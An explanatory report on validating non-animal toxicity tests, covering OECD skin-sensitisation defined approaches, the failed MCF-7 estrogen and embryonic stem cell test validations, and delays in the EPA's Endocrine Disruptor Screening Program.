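Voting also helps less than one might expect. Counting borderline results as ordinary positives and negatives, the three tests detect 70%, 71% and 81% of the chemicals that are positive in the LLNA. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least two would catch a given sensitiser would be

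$$s_1s_2s_3+s_1s_2(1-s_3)+s_1(1-s_2)s_3+(1-s_1)s_2s_3\approx 0.83$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three sensitivities. The actual figure is 74%, or 100 of 135. Of the 35 misses, 19 were chemicals that the DPRA and KeratinoSens both cleared, outvoting h-CLAT, which had been right by the LLNA's standard. The tests share some blind spots, and a second test with the same blind spot adds false confidence. Some of the 35 may be the LLNA's mistakes, though, which is why the human data matter.

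### Comparison with human data

The OECD's experts collected 2,277 results from patch tests on volunteers, going back to the late 1950s. Most of these tests had used a single dose, often too high or too low to show how to classify the chemical. About 73% of the usable results didn't show clearly whether the chemical was a sensitiser. By weighing several results together, the experts classified 66 chemicals, 55 as sensitisers and 11 as non-sensitisers.

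| Method | Sensitisers identified | Non-sensitisers identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-out-of-three rule, conclusive results only | 42 of 47 (89%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 88% |
| Two-out-of-three rule, all results | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| DPRA alone, all results | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| LLNA | 44 of 47 (94%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 58% |

The OECD concludes that the rule is comparable to the LLNA or better on every measure, which is generous on sensitivity. The rule missed five sensitisers and the LLNA missed three, and the gap is wider if inconclusive chemicals are counted. Missing a sensitiser is a worse error than a false positive when the aim is to protect people from allergies.

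The rule's advantage is that it raises far fewer false alarms. Even with so few non-sensitisers, the difference is probably real, since the 95% intervals hardly overlap (53–98% for the rule and 6–55% for the LLNA). But the LLNA would probably do better than 22% on a more typical mix of chemicals. Six of the 11 human non-sensitisers are very oily, and most of the LLNA's false alarms were on chemicals of this kind.

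In ICCVAM's 1999 evaluation, the LLNA had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 67% against human data. In the OECD's 2021 evaluation, the figures were 94% and 22%. The test had hardly changed, but the human reference data had. ICCVAM included allergens from diagnostic panels without vetting them further, while the OECD used only tests on volunteers and classified each chemical afresh. Both comparisons relied on fewer than ten non-sensitisers. Anyone who had set a minimum score for the LLNA against human data could have made it pass or fail by choosing which data to use.

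When all results are counted, the DPRA does about as well as the combination, which counts against the argument that no single test is enough. The combination has a clearer advantage on chemicals that need oxygen or enzymes to become reactive. Among those with conclusive results, it caught 19 of 23, while the DPRA caught 19 of 26. The combination also covers more than one step, so it is less likely to fail on a kind of chemical not represented among the 66. Still, much of the improvement in the headline figures comes from excluding uncertain results.

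Guideline 497 required no ring trial of the combination. The three tests had already been through their own trials, and the rule for combining them leaves no room for judgement, so a laboratory that can run the tests can apply the rule. Nicole Kleinstreuer, a former director of NICEATM, called Guideline 497 the first of its type intended to fully replace animal tests, according to CosmeticsDesign's *OECD non-animal skin sensitisation guideline a ‘landmark’ move* (2021).

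### From yes or no to a dose

A regulator may also need to know how strong a sensitiser is. The 2021 guideline included a points system for this. A chemical gets 0 to 3 points for its DPRA result, 0 to 3 for h-CLAT and 0 or 1 for a computer prediction based on its structure. The system has two versions, which differ only in the software used for the prediction. A total of 6 or 7 means a strong sensitiser (Category 1A), 2 to 5 means a weaker one (1B), and 0 or 1 means the chemical is unclassified.

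The developers had required all 7 points for a strong sensitiser, but the OECD's experts lowered this to 6 to identify more strong sensitisers. With the new threshold, the first version correctly identified 65% of the strong human sensitisers for which it gave a conclusive result, compared with 56% for the LLNA, and it classified none of them as non-sensitisers. Like the LLNA, the points system often classifies non-sensitisers as sensitisers, and its specificity against human data is 44%. This may be partly because the software's developers trained it on results from mice and guinea pigs.

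Categories still don't tell a cosmetics company how much of an ingredient it can safely put in a face cream. For that, it needs a point of departure, a dose from which to calculate a safe level. In June 2025 the OECD added a third part to the guideline for this purpose, containing a statistical model called SARA-ICE. Unilever and NICEATM developed it from data on more than 400 chemicals. According to Unilever's *SARA-ICE defined approach added to OECD skin sensitization guideline* (2025), it estimates the dose with a 1% chance of sensitising people. The company can then compare this dose with what customers would actually get on their skin:

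$$\text{margin of exposure}=\frac{\text{estimated dose with a 1\% chance of sensitisation}}{\text{dose on the customer's skin}}$$

If the estimated dose were 500 micrograms per square centimetre and the cream left 2 on the skin, the margin would be 250, and someone would still have to decide whether that is enough. SARA-ICE can use results from several laboratory tests, including the DPRA, KeratinoSens and h-CLAT. It is Bayesian, meaning that it treats the dose as uncertain and updates its estimate as results come in. Its developers built it using both LLNA and human results, so old animal data still influence predictions for new chemicals.

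The 2025 update also allowed more laboratory tests in the two-out-of-three rule and the points system. Before that, a laboratory could not replace a test named in the guideline with a similar validated one. The similar test's developer first had to show that the approach still worked with that test.

In 2026 the OECD added a second way to estimate a dose, a regression model developed under Swiss leadership. The model combines results from cell tests with the kinetic DPRA, a later version of the DPRA that measures how quickly a chemical reacts with a peptide. By itself, the kinetic DPRA can identify strong sensitisers but can't tell weak ones from harmless chemicals, according to the OECD's *Test Guideline No. 442C* (2023). In 2026 the OECD also added Epi2SensA and α-Sens, two tests of the keratinocyte step, to TG 442D (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026, *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates*).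 α-Sens does not use fetal bovine serum, a common ingredient of cell cultures that comes from the blood of unborn calves.

### Timelines

| Method | Experiments or development | Adoption by the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| LLNA | Studies between laboratories published 1991–1998; ICCVAM review January 1998 to February 1999 | TG 429, 2002 |
| DPRA | Ring trial with three laboratories | TG 442C, 2015 |
| KeratinoSens | Ring trial from mid-2009 to early 2010 | TG 442D, 2015 |
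| h-CLAT | Ring trial with four laboratories | TG 442E, 2016 |
| Kinetic DPRA | About three years for the ring trial and adoption together | Added to TG 442C in the early 2020s |
| Two-out-of-three rule and points system | Project began in 2017, using existing data | Guideline 497, June 2021 |
| SARA-ICE | Feasibility study began in 2021, drafting in 2024 | Added to Guideline 497, June 2025 |
| Regression model | Second round of comments from November 2025 to January 2026 | Added to Guideline 497, 2026 |

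The KeratinoSens trial took less than a year, and adoption came about five years after it ended. The kinetic DPRA's trial and adoption together took about three years. It was a variant of a test that already had a guideline, so regulators knew the chemistry and had a text to amend. The OECD did not publish its account of the steps in skin allergy until 2012, after the KeratinoSens trial had finished. Until then, regulators had no agreed way to use a test that measured only one of those steps. That probably explains part of the KeratinoSens delay, though not necessarily most of it.

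Guideline 497 is a more informative case because its developers did not have to wait for a ring trial. The national co-ordinators held a special session on it in December 2017, and an expert group began work in early 2018. Drafts went out for comment in September 2019 and December 2020, according to Strickland, a scientist who worked for NICEATM's support contractor. The co-ordinators endorsed the guideline in April 2021. Over those roughly three years, the experts vetted old mouse and human results, decided how to treat borderline and oily chemicals, and agreed on the text.

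## Methods that failed validation, or passed and were not adopted

Most of the skin and eye tests eventually came into regulatory use, some only for narrow purposes, but two other well-known tests did not. The MCF-7 cell proliferation assay, a test for chemicals that act like the hormone estrogen, failed because laboratories couldn't reproduce each other's results. The embryonic stem cell test, for chemicals that harm embryos, passed a European trial around 2000 but did worse on new chemicals, and the OECD never adopted it as a guideline.

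### A test for estrogen-like chemicals

MCF-7 cells come from a human breast cancer and multiply when exposed to estrogen. CertiChem, a company in Austin, Texas, used them to look for agonists, which imitate estrogen, and antagonists, which block it. The EPA needed such tests because Congress had told it to screen pesticides for estrogen-like effects.

A technician grows the cells in an estrogen-free liquid and adds the chemical at 12 concentrations. After six days, the amount of DNA in each well shows how much the cells have multiplied. If they have grown clearly more than untreated cells, the technician repeats the test with a drug that blocks the estrogen receptor. The chemical counts as an agonist if the extra growth disappears.

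To test for antagonists, the technician also gives the cells a little estradiol, the main natural estrogen, and checks whether the chemical slows their growth. A poison would also slow growth, so a confirmation run uses a thousand times as much estradiol. If growth recovers, the chemical was probably competing with estradiol for the receptor, and it counts as an antagonist.

CertiChem says it nominated the MCF-7 cell proliferation test on 4 June 2004, but NICEATM's *Pre-Screen Evaluation* (2006) gives the date as 4 June 2005. In November 2006 ICCVAM's scientific advisers made a multi-laboratory study a high priority, according to The Rose Sheet's *SACATM*. NICEATM organised the study with the Japanese and Korean validation centres and reported the results in its *Draft Validation Study Report MCF-7 Cell Proliferation Test Method* (2012). CertiChem tested 78 coded chemicals, and Hiyoshi Corporation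 in Japan and the Korea Food and Drug Administration (KFDA) tested 26 of them.

| Measure | CertiChem | Hiyoshi | KFDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agonist test: correct, of 17 reference chemicals | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Agonist test: same result in every repeat, of 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Antagonist test: correct, of 13 reference chemicals | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Antagonist test: same result in every repeat, of 12 | 8 | 4 | 11 |

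All three laboratories agreed on 19 of the 26 chemicals (73%) in the agonist test and 14 (54%) in the antagonist test. Both rates are below the 80% target typical of skin and eye trials. Only three of the 13 reference chemicals for the antagonist test were antagonists, so a laboratory that classified every chemical as negative would have got ten right, more than either Hiyoshi or KFDA did.

### Where the laboratories disagreed

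NICEATM's results for individual chemicals show a pattern that the overall percentages hide. If two laboratories classify $a$ and $b$ of the 26 chemicals as antagonists, then by chance alone they should agree on about

$$\frac{ab+(26-a)(26-b)}{26}$$

CertiChem found eight antagonists, Hiyoshi five and KFDA six.

| Pair of laboratories | Chemicals agreed on | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hiyoshi and KFDA | 23 | 17.3 |
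| CertiChem and Hiyoshi | 17 | 16.1 |
| CertiChem and KFDA | 14 | 15.7 |

The two outside laboratories agreed well with each other, but neither agreed with the developer, CertiChem, much more than chance would predict. The outside laboratories also made four of the same mistakes on the 13 reference chemicals. Random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, so it looks as if CertiChem was consistently doing something that the other two weren't, or the reverse.

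Much of the disagreement arose in the confirmation run. For five of the 12 disputed chemicals, all three laboratories got a positive result in the main antagonist test but disagreed on whether it was confirmed. Laboratories normally did the confirmation run only once per chemical, so NICEATM couldn't measure its repeatability, even though it could overturn several earlier results. CertiChem repeated it for 4-hydroxytamoxifen, a known antagonist, and got a negative result followed by a positive one, which counted as a correct classification. Hiyoshi and KFDA each got one negative run for the same chemical, which counted as an error.

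The protocol used dibenzo[a,h]anthracene as the weak antagonist control for the main test, but laboratories didn't include it as a control in confirmation runs. When Hiyoshi and KFDA tested it as a coded sample, both classified it as a non-antagonist because it failed confirmation. If each outside laboratory had tested it in a few confirmation runs before the trial, the managers would probably have seen that something was wrong.

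They had another chance partway through, when the three laboratories agreed on only eight of the first 12 shared chemicals in each version of the test. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 39% to 86%, so it didn't prove that the test would fail, but it was a good reason to find out why the laboratories disagreed before testing another 14 chemicals.

### The cause, as far as anyone knows

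The study ended in 2011 and cost over $4 million, roughly ten times the average for a validation study. In September 2025 Harrill told ICCVAM's advisers that it had failed because of minor differences in laboratory practice, according to the National Toxicology Program's *Summary Minutes Scientific Advisory Committee on Alternative Toxicological Methods Meeting* (2025). When asked whether the problem had been solved, Warren Casey, who had helped manage the study, said the differences were only a probable cause. The funding had run out, and nobody knew whether fixing the problem would uncover others. Neither the minutes nor NICEATM's draft report identifies the differences.

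The cells are another possible cause. CertiChem sent both laboratories cells from its own bank, and each laboratory grew and froze its own stocks. MCF-7 cells can change during this process. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* describes experiments in which one person in one laboratory compared two lines from the same supplier's batch. Estradiol made one line multiply significantly, but not the other. There is no evidence that this happened in the validation study, and the cells at Hiyoshi and KFDA clearly responded to estrogen, since both laboratories identified most of the agonists.

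The problem was not visible in CertiChem's own results. CertiChem classified 39 of 41 reference chemicals correctly in the agonist test and 23 of 25 in the antagonist test. *A robotic MCF-7:WS8 cell proliferation assay* (Casey, Yang and colleagues) reported only these results and concluded that the test was at least as accurate as methods the EPA and the OECD already accepted. Five of the six authors worked or had worked for CertiChem or owned stock in it. The figures were right for CertiChem's laboratory, but a regulator who relied on them would have expected the same accuracy in other laboratories.

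A competing estrogen test, LUMI-CELL, met the requirement for agreement between laboratories. It went through its own study in three laboratories, and US agencies accepted it for screening in 2012.

### The embryonic stem cell test

The standard test for whether a chemical harms embryos is to give it to pregnant rats or rabbits and examine the fetuses. The embryonic stem cell test uses mouse stem cells instead. After about ten days in culture, many of them turn into heart muscle and visibly beat. A technician finds the concentrations of a chemical that halve three things: the development of heart muscle, the growth of the stem cells and the growth of ordinary mouse cells. A chemical that stops heart muscle from forming at a concentration too low to hurt ordinary cells is likely to be a danger to embryos. A fixed formula uses the three concentrations to classify the chemical as strongly, weakly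 or not toxic to embryos.

In ECVAM's trial, four laboratories tested 20 coded chemicals. The test gave the right class in 78% of experiments, compared with about a third expected from guessing. ECVAM's scientific advisory committee endorsed the test as scientifically valid.

But 20 chemicals are too few to represent the many ways chemicals can harm an embryo. If they are treated as a random sample, a score of 78% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 91%. When ReProTect, a research project funded by the European Commission, later tried the test on more chemicals, the test's accuracy fell well below 78%. Experts from ECVAM and ReProTect concluded that the formula and the applicability domain both needed more work.

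Regulators had other reasons not to replace the animal study with the stem cell test. A dish of stem cells has no placenta, and it can't process chemicals as a mother's liver does, making some harmless ones harmful and some harmful ones harmless. The test looks at how heart muscle develops, but other tissues can also develop abnormally. The animal study also shows which malformations occur and at what dose, and regulators use that dose to set safe limits. A label such as "weakly toxic to embryos" doesn't give them a dose. More than two decades after the trial, the test still has no OECD Test Guideline, though researchers have continued to modify it. One study summarised by the Hatano Research Institute (2012) tried other lines of stem cells, because the protocol allowed only one.

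The test was weak at predicting the effects of unfamiliar chemicals. A better ring trial wouldn't have helped much, because four laboratories testing the same 20 chemicals can't reveal much about that weakness. ECVAM's design required 80 combinations of chemical and laboratory. For the same effort, two laboratories could have tested the 20 chemicals to check reproducibility, and one of them could have tested 40 more. Finding 40 more chemicals with good reference data would have been harder than testing them.

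### Other faults that trials have exposed

Many of the faults that have disrupted ring trials are mundane. The right-hand column suggests a cheaper way to look for each one.

| Fault | What happened | Cheaper check before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticware | Products from the same manufacturer behaved differently depending on the region where laboratories bought them | Each laboratory runs the controls in its own plasticware |
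| Unstable cells | Cells, or the receptor genes that developers had added to them, stopped working properly after transfer | Grow the cells for as long as the trial will last and keep testing them with a known chemical |
| Shipping delays | Late deliveries affected tests that depend on fresh material | Send a trial shipment and test what arrives |
| Unclear protocol | Laboratories interpreted the same instructions differently | An outside laboratory runs the test from the written text alone |
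| Reporting errors | Laboratories filled in their results wrongly | Practise with invented data |

None of these checks requires dozens of coded chemicals, and some require none. They wouldn't catch every problem, because a manufacturer can change its plastic halfway through a trial, or a parcel can get stuck at customs even though the test shipment cleared. Harrill also reported that laboratories often blame long delays on the loss of key staff or equipment, which no test of the method would predict.

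In a trial of AR-CALUX, a test for chemicals that affect male hormones, the laboratories first attended a training session and then tested six uncoded chemicals. *Reliability of the AR-CALUX® In Vitro Method* reports that two laboratories picked up hormone activity from their own glass or plastic equipment. In a coded trial, this contamination might have looked like a series of false positives. The organisers found it at this early stage, so the laboratories could deal with it before their results counted. AR-CALUX is now part of an OECD guideline.

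Another option is to plan for a first round that goes badly. In *Interlaboratory Evaluation of in Vitro Cytotoxicity and Inflammatory Responses to Engineered Nanomaterials*, eight laboratories ran some or all of two rounds of cell tests on manufactured nanoparticles. They found several technical problems in the first round, revised the protocols, and got significantly closer results in the second. The disagreement in the first round was useful because they wanted to find out why results varied, but in a formal validation trial it could have made the test fail.

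Reviewers can sometimes reject a weak test without new experiments. In 2009 ICCVAM reviewed two eye tests, one based on the release of a dye from cells and the other on damage to red blood cells. It found that neither had been adequately validated for regulatory use.

### Useful failures and avoidable ones

Part of the $4 million spent on MCF-7 paid for developing the protocol, which any serious user would have needed, so the whole sum should not be counted as the cost of requiring reproducible tests. The ring trial also served its purpose by preventing real harm. If the OECD had adopted the antagonist test, Mutual Acceptance of Data would have required every member country to accept results that depended heavily on which laboratory the company hired. A company could have looked for a laboratory that would give it the result it wanted.

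A smaller experiment could have shown earlier that the test wasn't ready, and the money and time spent after that point were avoidable. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how much that was. But seven years is a long time to find out that a second laboratory can't reproduce a confirmation run, and by then there was no money left to try to repair the test.

Some toxicologists have proposed making the smaller experiment routine. *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* proposes training a second, independent laboratory and having it test a small number of coded chemicals. Petersen, Elliott and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Framework for Enabling High Quality Measurements in New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, describe how to build quality checks into the protocol. A weak antagonist control in the MCF-7 confirmation run would have been one such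 check.

In 2025, Ellen Berg, a member of ICCVAM's advisory committee, drew a similar lesson, warning against starting validation, or even the transfer to another laboratory, too soon. At the same meeting, Kristie Sullivan of the Institute for In Vitro Sciences, a non-profit laboratory, complained that validation was already too slow and the bar too high, according to the National Toxicology Program. The two views are compatible if the early checks are small and replace some later work, but Sullivan's complaint gets stronger if validation bodies add the checks to their existing requirements.

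Early checks also help only if somebody acts on them. The laboratories' results differed widely in the prevalidation of Skin², but the test still went on to a full trial and failed it.

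## The US endocrine screening law that required validated tests

The EPA was looking for estrogen tests like MCF-7 because of the Food Quality Protection Act, passed in August 1996. The act required the agency to use validated tests to screen pesticides for endocrine disruption, which means mimicking, blocking or interfering with hormones. No validated tests existed at the time, and the EPA announced its first set thirteen years later, in October 2009. *Failure to Launch* (Maffini and Vandenberg, 2022) reports that by 2022 the EPA had not declared any pesticide an endocrine disruptor through the programme.

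The validation requirement explains only part of the regulator's slow progress. Validation accounts for much of the time before 2009, but the programme did no better once the tests were ready.

### What Congress asked for

Congress told the EPA to develop a screening programme "using appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information". The programme was meant to determine whether a substance may have an effect in people "similar to an effect produced by a naturally occurring estrogen". The EPA could add other hormonal effects. The programme had to be running by August 1999 and cover every pesticide ingredient, including "inert" ones that don't kill pests themselves. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023) sets out these duties.

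If testing shows that a substance has an endocrine effect on people, the EPA must take appropriate action to protect public health. The provision doesn't itself authorize the EPA to restrict a chemical, so the agency has to act under other laws, mainly the one that governs pesticide sales. Congress didn't define "validated" in the provision or specify who should decide whether a test qualified.

The requirement for validated tests applied to the screening programme, not to pesticide regulation in general. Between August 1999 and September 2009, the EPA reviewed 1,095 pesticides and regulated 79 of them because of their endocrine effects, without using the programme (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2011, *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls*). The lack of validated tests prevented systematic screening, but the agency could still act when it had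 other evidence.

### Two tiers of tests

In October 1996 the EPA set up an advisory committee with members from industry, government, universities, and environmental and public health groups. In its 1998 report, the committee recommended two tiers of tests. First-tier tests show whether a chemical might interact with a hormone system. Second-tier tests take longer and show whether the chemical does harm, and at what dose. The first tier is a trigger test, meaning that its result can create an obligation, in this case for the manufacturer to pay for the second tier.

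The EPA eventually settled on 11 first-tier tests:

| Test | What the laboratory looks for | Live animals |
|---|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor binding | Whether the chemical attaches to the estrogen receptor | None |
| Estrogen receptor activation | Whether it switches on a gene through that receptor | None |
| Androgen receptor binding | Whether it attaches to the receptor for male sex hormones | None |
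| Steroidogenesis | Whether cells make more or less sex hormone | None |
| Aromatase | Whether it blocks an enzyme that makes estrogen | None |
| Uterotrophic | Growth of the uterus | Rats |
| Hershberger | Growth of tissues that depend on male hormones | Rats |
| Female pubertal | Timing of puberty, and thyroid changes | Rats |
| Male pubertal | Timing of puberty, and thyroid changes | Rats |
| Fish reproduction | Egg-laying and related changes | Fish |
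| Amphibian metamorphosis | How tadpoles develop, which depends on thyroid hormone | Frogs |

With so many tests, the rule for combining them matters a good deal. Under the original plan, a chemical that was positive in even one first-tier test would go on to the second tier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Exposure to Endocrine Disruptors* (2009). Suppose that each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless chemicals, and that the tests make their errors independently. (The EPA has published no such figure, and related tests would probably share some errors.) The chance that a harmless chemical goes on to the second tier is then

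$$1-0.95^{11}\approx 0.43$$

If the rule required at least two positive results, the chance would be

$$1-0.95^{11}-11\times 0.05\times 0.95^{10}\approx 0.10$$

The tests are identical in both cases, so validating each of them wouldn't show which rule to use. The EPA chose to weigh all the results together with other evidence, case by case, rather than adopt either rule. It published its final guidance on how to do this in 2011, about two years after it began ordering tests. The EPA also stresses that a positive first-tier result doesn't mean it has concluded that the chemical is an endocrine disruptor.

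The committee wanted much broader screening than Congress did. It recommended screening many chemicals besides pesticides, and looking for effects on androgens (male sex hormones) and thyroid hormones as well as estrogen, in both wildlife and people. It started with a list of 87,000 chemicals and cut it to 62,000 by removing polymers too large to have hormonal effects. The EPA adopted most of the committee's recommendations in 1998. In 1999, a joint panel of the agency's scientific advisers suggested that it first try the tests on 50 to 100 chemicals, then drop any tests that didn't work.

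### The lawsuit and the missed deadlines

In 1999 the EPA promised to validate nine first-tier tests within two years, according to Maffini and Vandenberg. On 3 August 1999, the day Congress's three-year deadline expired, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and six other groups sued the agency for missing it.

The EPA says it met the deadline because it began implementing the programme in 1998 and Congress never specified when it should finish. That reading of "implement" may be defensible, but it makes the deadline nearly meaningless, since it counts the deadline as met even though the agency had no validated test to run.

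The parties settled in January 2001. In the *Settlement Agreement*, they defined validation much as the OECD later did in GD 34. The EPA also accepted a new set of dates. The Inspector General compared them with what happened:

| Step | Date in the settlement | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a draft list of chemicals | December 2002 | June 2007 | 4 years 6 months |
| Finish validating the first-tier tests | December 2003 | October 2009 | 5 years 10 months |
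| Start requiring first-tier tests | December 2003 | October 2009 | 5 years 10 months |
| Start requiring second-tier tests | December 2004 | Not done by February 2011 | At least 6 years 2 months |

The EPA was supposed to finish validating the first-tier tests and start requiring companies to run them by the same day, which left no time for the steps in between. The agreement was also weak. The EPA promised only its "best efforts", and if it missed a date, it had to send the plaintiffs a progress report twice a year explaining the delay and giving a new estimate. The plaintiffs could return to court after trying to negotiate, but they had agreed not to ask a judge to hold the agency in contempt.

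### Why the tests took so long

The estrogen receptor binding test is the best-documented example. The EPA first hoped to validate it from existing data and literature, but an expert panel found the data insufficient and recommended a study in several laboratories. That study began in August 2002. The EPA was still promising to finish soon for most of the next seven years, as its reports to NRDC show:

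| Report to NRDC | Months the EPA expected to need | Months it needed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 17 | 71 |
| March 2005 | 10 | 49 |
| February 2006 | 11 | 38 |
| January 2007 | 6 | 27 |
| December 2007 | 3 | 16 |
| June 2008 | 6 | 10 |
| December 2008 | 3 | 4 |

The comparison is slightly harsh because some of these estimates left out peer review, but the EPA never told NRDC that it was more than 17 months from finishing. Nine of its 11 updates after May 2003 pushed the date back, by four and a half years in total. The agency blamed broken equipment, contract problems and laboratories that didn't get reasonable results. It had originally allowed at most a year each for prevalidation and the main study. A manager told the Inspector General that the programme hadn't understood how complex validation was until years after the settlement, which explains the early bad estimates better than the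 later ones.

Several other tests were also delayed. In May 2003 the EPA expected to finish peer review of the Hershberger test in March 2004, but it finished in September 2006. The reviews of the aromatase test, the fish test and the two puberty tests were each about three years late.

A 2004 White House review, *Endocrine Disruptors*, found that the EPA had set its original targets on the assumption that every study would be performed perfectly and give clear results. But some experiments failed, and the laboratories could run only a limited number at once. They also had to wait for animals to reach the right age. Further delays came from contracts, consulting the advisory committee and co-ordinating with other countries.

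Some candidate tests did not work well enough. In early 2003 the EPA replaced a thyroid test on frogs with the one on tadpoles. It later gave up on a test that used slices of testis. It also gave up on a test that exposed rats in the womb and through their mothers' milk, because that test was too complex and slow for screening.

The cost of validating the tests is hard to separate from the cost of inventing them. In 1998 the advisory committee had found only a few tests to start from, and the EPA's research office did the underlying research for nine of the 11 tests in the first tier. Even if Congress had not required validation, somebody would have had to develop most of these tests and write protocols that contract laboratories could follow.

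ICCVAM played a supporting role. The EPA ran most of the validation itself, with advice from a subcommittee set up in October 2001 and then from the full committee that replaced it in 2004. ICCVAM published an evaluation of estrogen and androgen receptor tests in 2003, and the EPA consulted it on methods that would reduce animal use. Neither the MCF-7 test nor the LUMI-CELL test was ready in time for the 2009 list.

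### What the programme cost

The screening programme received $86.6 million for fiscal years 1999 to 2009, and the EPA's research office received a further $131.5 million for endocrine disruptor research from 1999 to 2010. Adding the two would greatly exaggerate the cost of validation. According to the Inspector General, the EPA budgeted only $14.6 million, or 23%, of the $64 million in research money for 2004 to 2009 to support screening and testing. At that share, about $30 million of the $131.5 million would have gone to the programme, though the true share may have been higher in the early years, when the research office was developing the tests.

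The $86.6 million also paid for things other than validation, including choosing chemicals, writing procedures and work on the second tier. Dividing it among the 11 first-tier tests gives nearly $8 million each, which is probably more than the programme office spent on validating each one.

According to the White House review, the average cost of testing one chemical in one laboratory in 2006 was $62,175. At that price, testing five chemicals in each of three laboratories would cost about $930,000, roughly two to three times Harrill's average for a whole validation study. The White House average covers a mix of cell tests, animal tests and literature reviews, so a cell test alone may well have cost less. The figure suggests that the programme was expensive partly because it included so many animal studies.

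### Was validation to blame?

In its reply to the 2011 audit, the EPA called the unpredictable challenges of validation "the most important factor affecting the overall timeline". It added that it had worked at least as quickly as ICCVAM and the OECD.

The managers' handling of the chemical list supports the first claim. In 2004 they decided to hold the list back until about a year before they expected validation to finish. They later told the Inspector General that publishing it late did no harm, because screening couldn't start until the tests were validated. If they were right, validation, rather than the late list, held up screening.

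The second claim is harder to accept for the estrogen binding test, which took six years and eight months from the start of its multi-laboratory study until it was ready for use. The European skin irritation trial and its review took about half as long. But the EPA was validating many tests at once, and several needed live animals at a particular stage of life, so its overall pace may have been reasonable.

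The Inspector General accepted that the task was difficult but also blamed poor management. After 14 years the programme had no management plan and no performance measures. It hadn't finalised its criteria for first-tier results or set any for second-tier results. It also hadn't worked out which chemicals it would screen, and officials' estimates of the number ranged from 40,000 to an unspecified lower figure.

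These were serious failings, but the audit doesn't show how much delay they caused, and a management plan wouldn't have fixed problems such as a laboratory's broken equipment. In 2004 the White House reviewers, who assessed the programme together with the research behind it, had scored it 91% for management and only 26% for results. A stronger sign of bad management is that the EPA set up its validation subcommittee more than five years after the Act, then kept giving estimates that its own experience had already discredited.

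The programme's greater scope is another common explanation for the delay, but at most a partial one. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Proposed Partial Settlement Agreement and Consent Decree* (2024), written by former EPA staff, blames the programme's cost and its separation from ordinary pesticide registration for underinvestment and delay. Work on androgens, thyroid hormones and wildlife must have taken staff and money away from estrogen. But the binding test still unfinished in early 2009 was for estrogen, the one hormone Congress had required the programme to cover. A programme limited to estrogen might have finished that test sooner with the extra staff, but it would still have had to deal with the laboratories' poor results.

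Groups outside the agency also made conflicting demands. Environmental groups sued to speed the programme up. Animal-welfare groups wanted fewer animal tests, and wanted the EPA to validate the remaining ones as strictly as the alternatives. In 2000 a federal advisory committee on alternative methods unanimously agreed that the animal tests needed robust validation too, according to PETA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*. This was consistent with the principles in GD 34, but it added work because six of the 11 tests used animals.

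Some manufacturers objected to the tests even after peer review. In July 2008 an advocacy group called the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness formally challenged the validation of one test, and CropLife America, a pesticide trade group, petitioned the EPA to delay the test orders. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency put off the orders until 2009 as a result. A legal requirement for validated tests gives opponents something to dispute, because nearly every validation study has some weakness. The dispute may have caused little delay in this case, since the EPA rejected the petition in April 2009, the same month it finished the estrogen binding test.

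The programme's history up to the EPA's new plan in 2023 divides roughly as follows:

| Period | Length | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 to December 1998 | 2 years 4 months | Designing the programme |
| December 1998 to October 2001 | 2 years 10 months | Outside review, the lawsuit and early work on the tests |
| October 2001 to April 2009 | 7 years 6 months | Most of the validation studies and peer reviews |
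| April to October 2009 | 6 months | Preparing to issue the test orders |
| October 2009 to October 2011 | 2 years | Manufacturers test the first chemicals |
| October 2011 to June 2015 | 3 years 8 months | The EPA evaluates the results |
| June 2015 to October 2023 | 8 years 4 months | Most of the recommended second-tier tests never ordered |

An EPA official told Congress in 2010 that validating the first tier had taken ten years, which would include some of the early work before October 2001. On either count, validation took between a quarter and two-fifths of these 27 years. It was the largest single cause of delay before 2009, though bad planning slowed it. It can't have caused the eight years of delay after June 2015.

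### After the tests were ready

Finishing the tests sped things up at first. The EPA announced the 11 tests on 21 October 2009 and began issuing orders eight days later, according to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024). It issued 758 orders for 67 chemicals, because many chemicals had several manufacturers or importers. These companies had 90 days to decide whether to run the tests, join with others to share the data, submit existing data or withdraw the pesticide. Those that ran the tests had two years to submit the results. Fifteen chemicals dropped out because companies cancelled or discontinued them, which left 52.

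In June 2015 the EPA published its conclusions on the 52 chemicals. Twenty showed no sign of interacting with the hormone systems. Another 14 showed that they might, but the agency already had enough information to conclude that they posed no risk. It recommended second-tier tests for the other 18, including wildlife tests for 17 of them.

The programme then stalled. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) found that the EPA hadn't ordered any of the wildlife tests. The agency had ordered human health studies for two pesticides and was still waiting for the data.

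The EPA had also started to reconsider its 2015 conclusions, using a new method that hadn't been through public comment or outside scientific review. Its draft conclusion was that no further wildlife tests were needed. The EPA re-examined only the 17 pesticides it had recommended for wildlife testing, not the 35 others, so the review could only shorten the testing list. The new method may have been more accurate than the old one, but applying it this way would shorten the list even if it wasn't. The Inspector General had warned in 2011 that setting criteria after seeing the data would look biased. The EPA followed that advice by publishing its guidance that year, but abandoned the guidance after seeing the results.

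The EPA made even less progress on a second list of chemicals. In 2009 Congress directed the agency to publish the list by October 2010 and to issue 25 test orders a year from it. The EPA published a draft within three weeks of the deadline, but took until June 2013 to finalise the list of 109 chemicals. By February 2021 it had issued no test orders for them. The number of registered pesticides grew from 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020. Even if the EPA had issued 25 orders a year and each had covered a different pesticide, testing the remaining 1,263 would have taken about 50 years.

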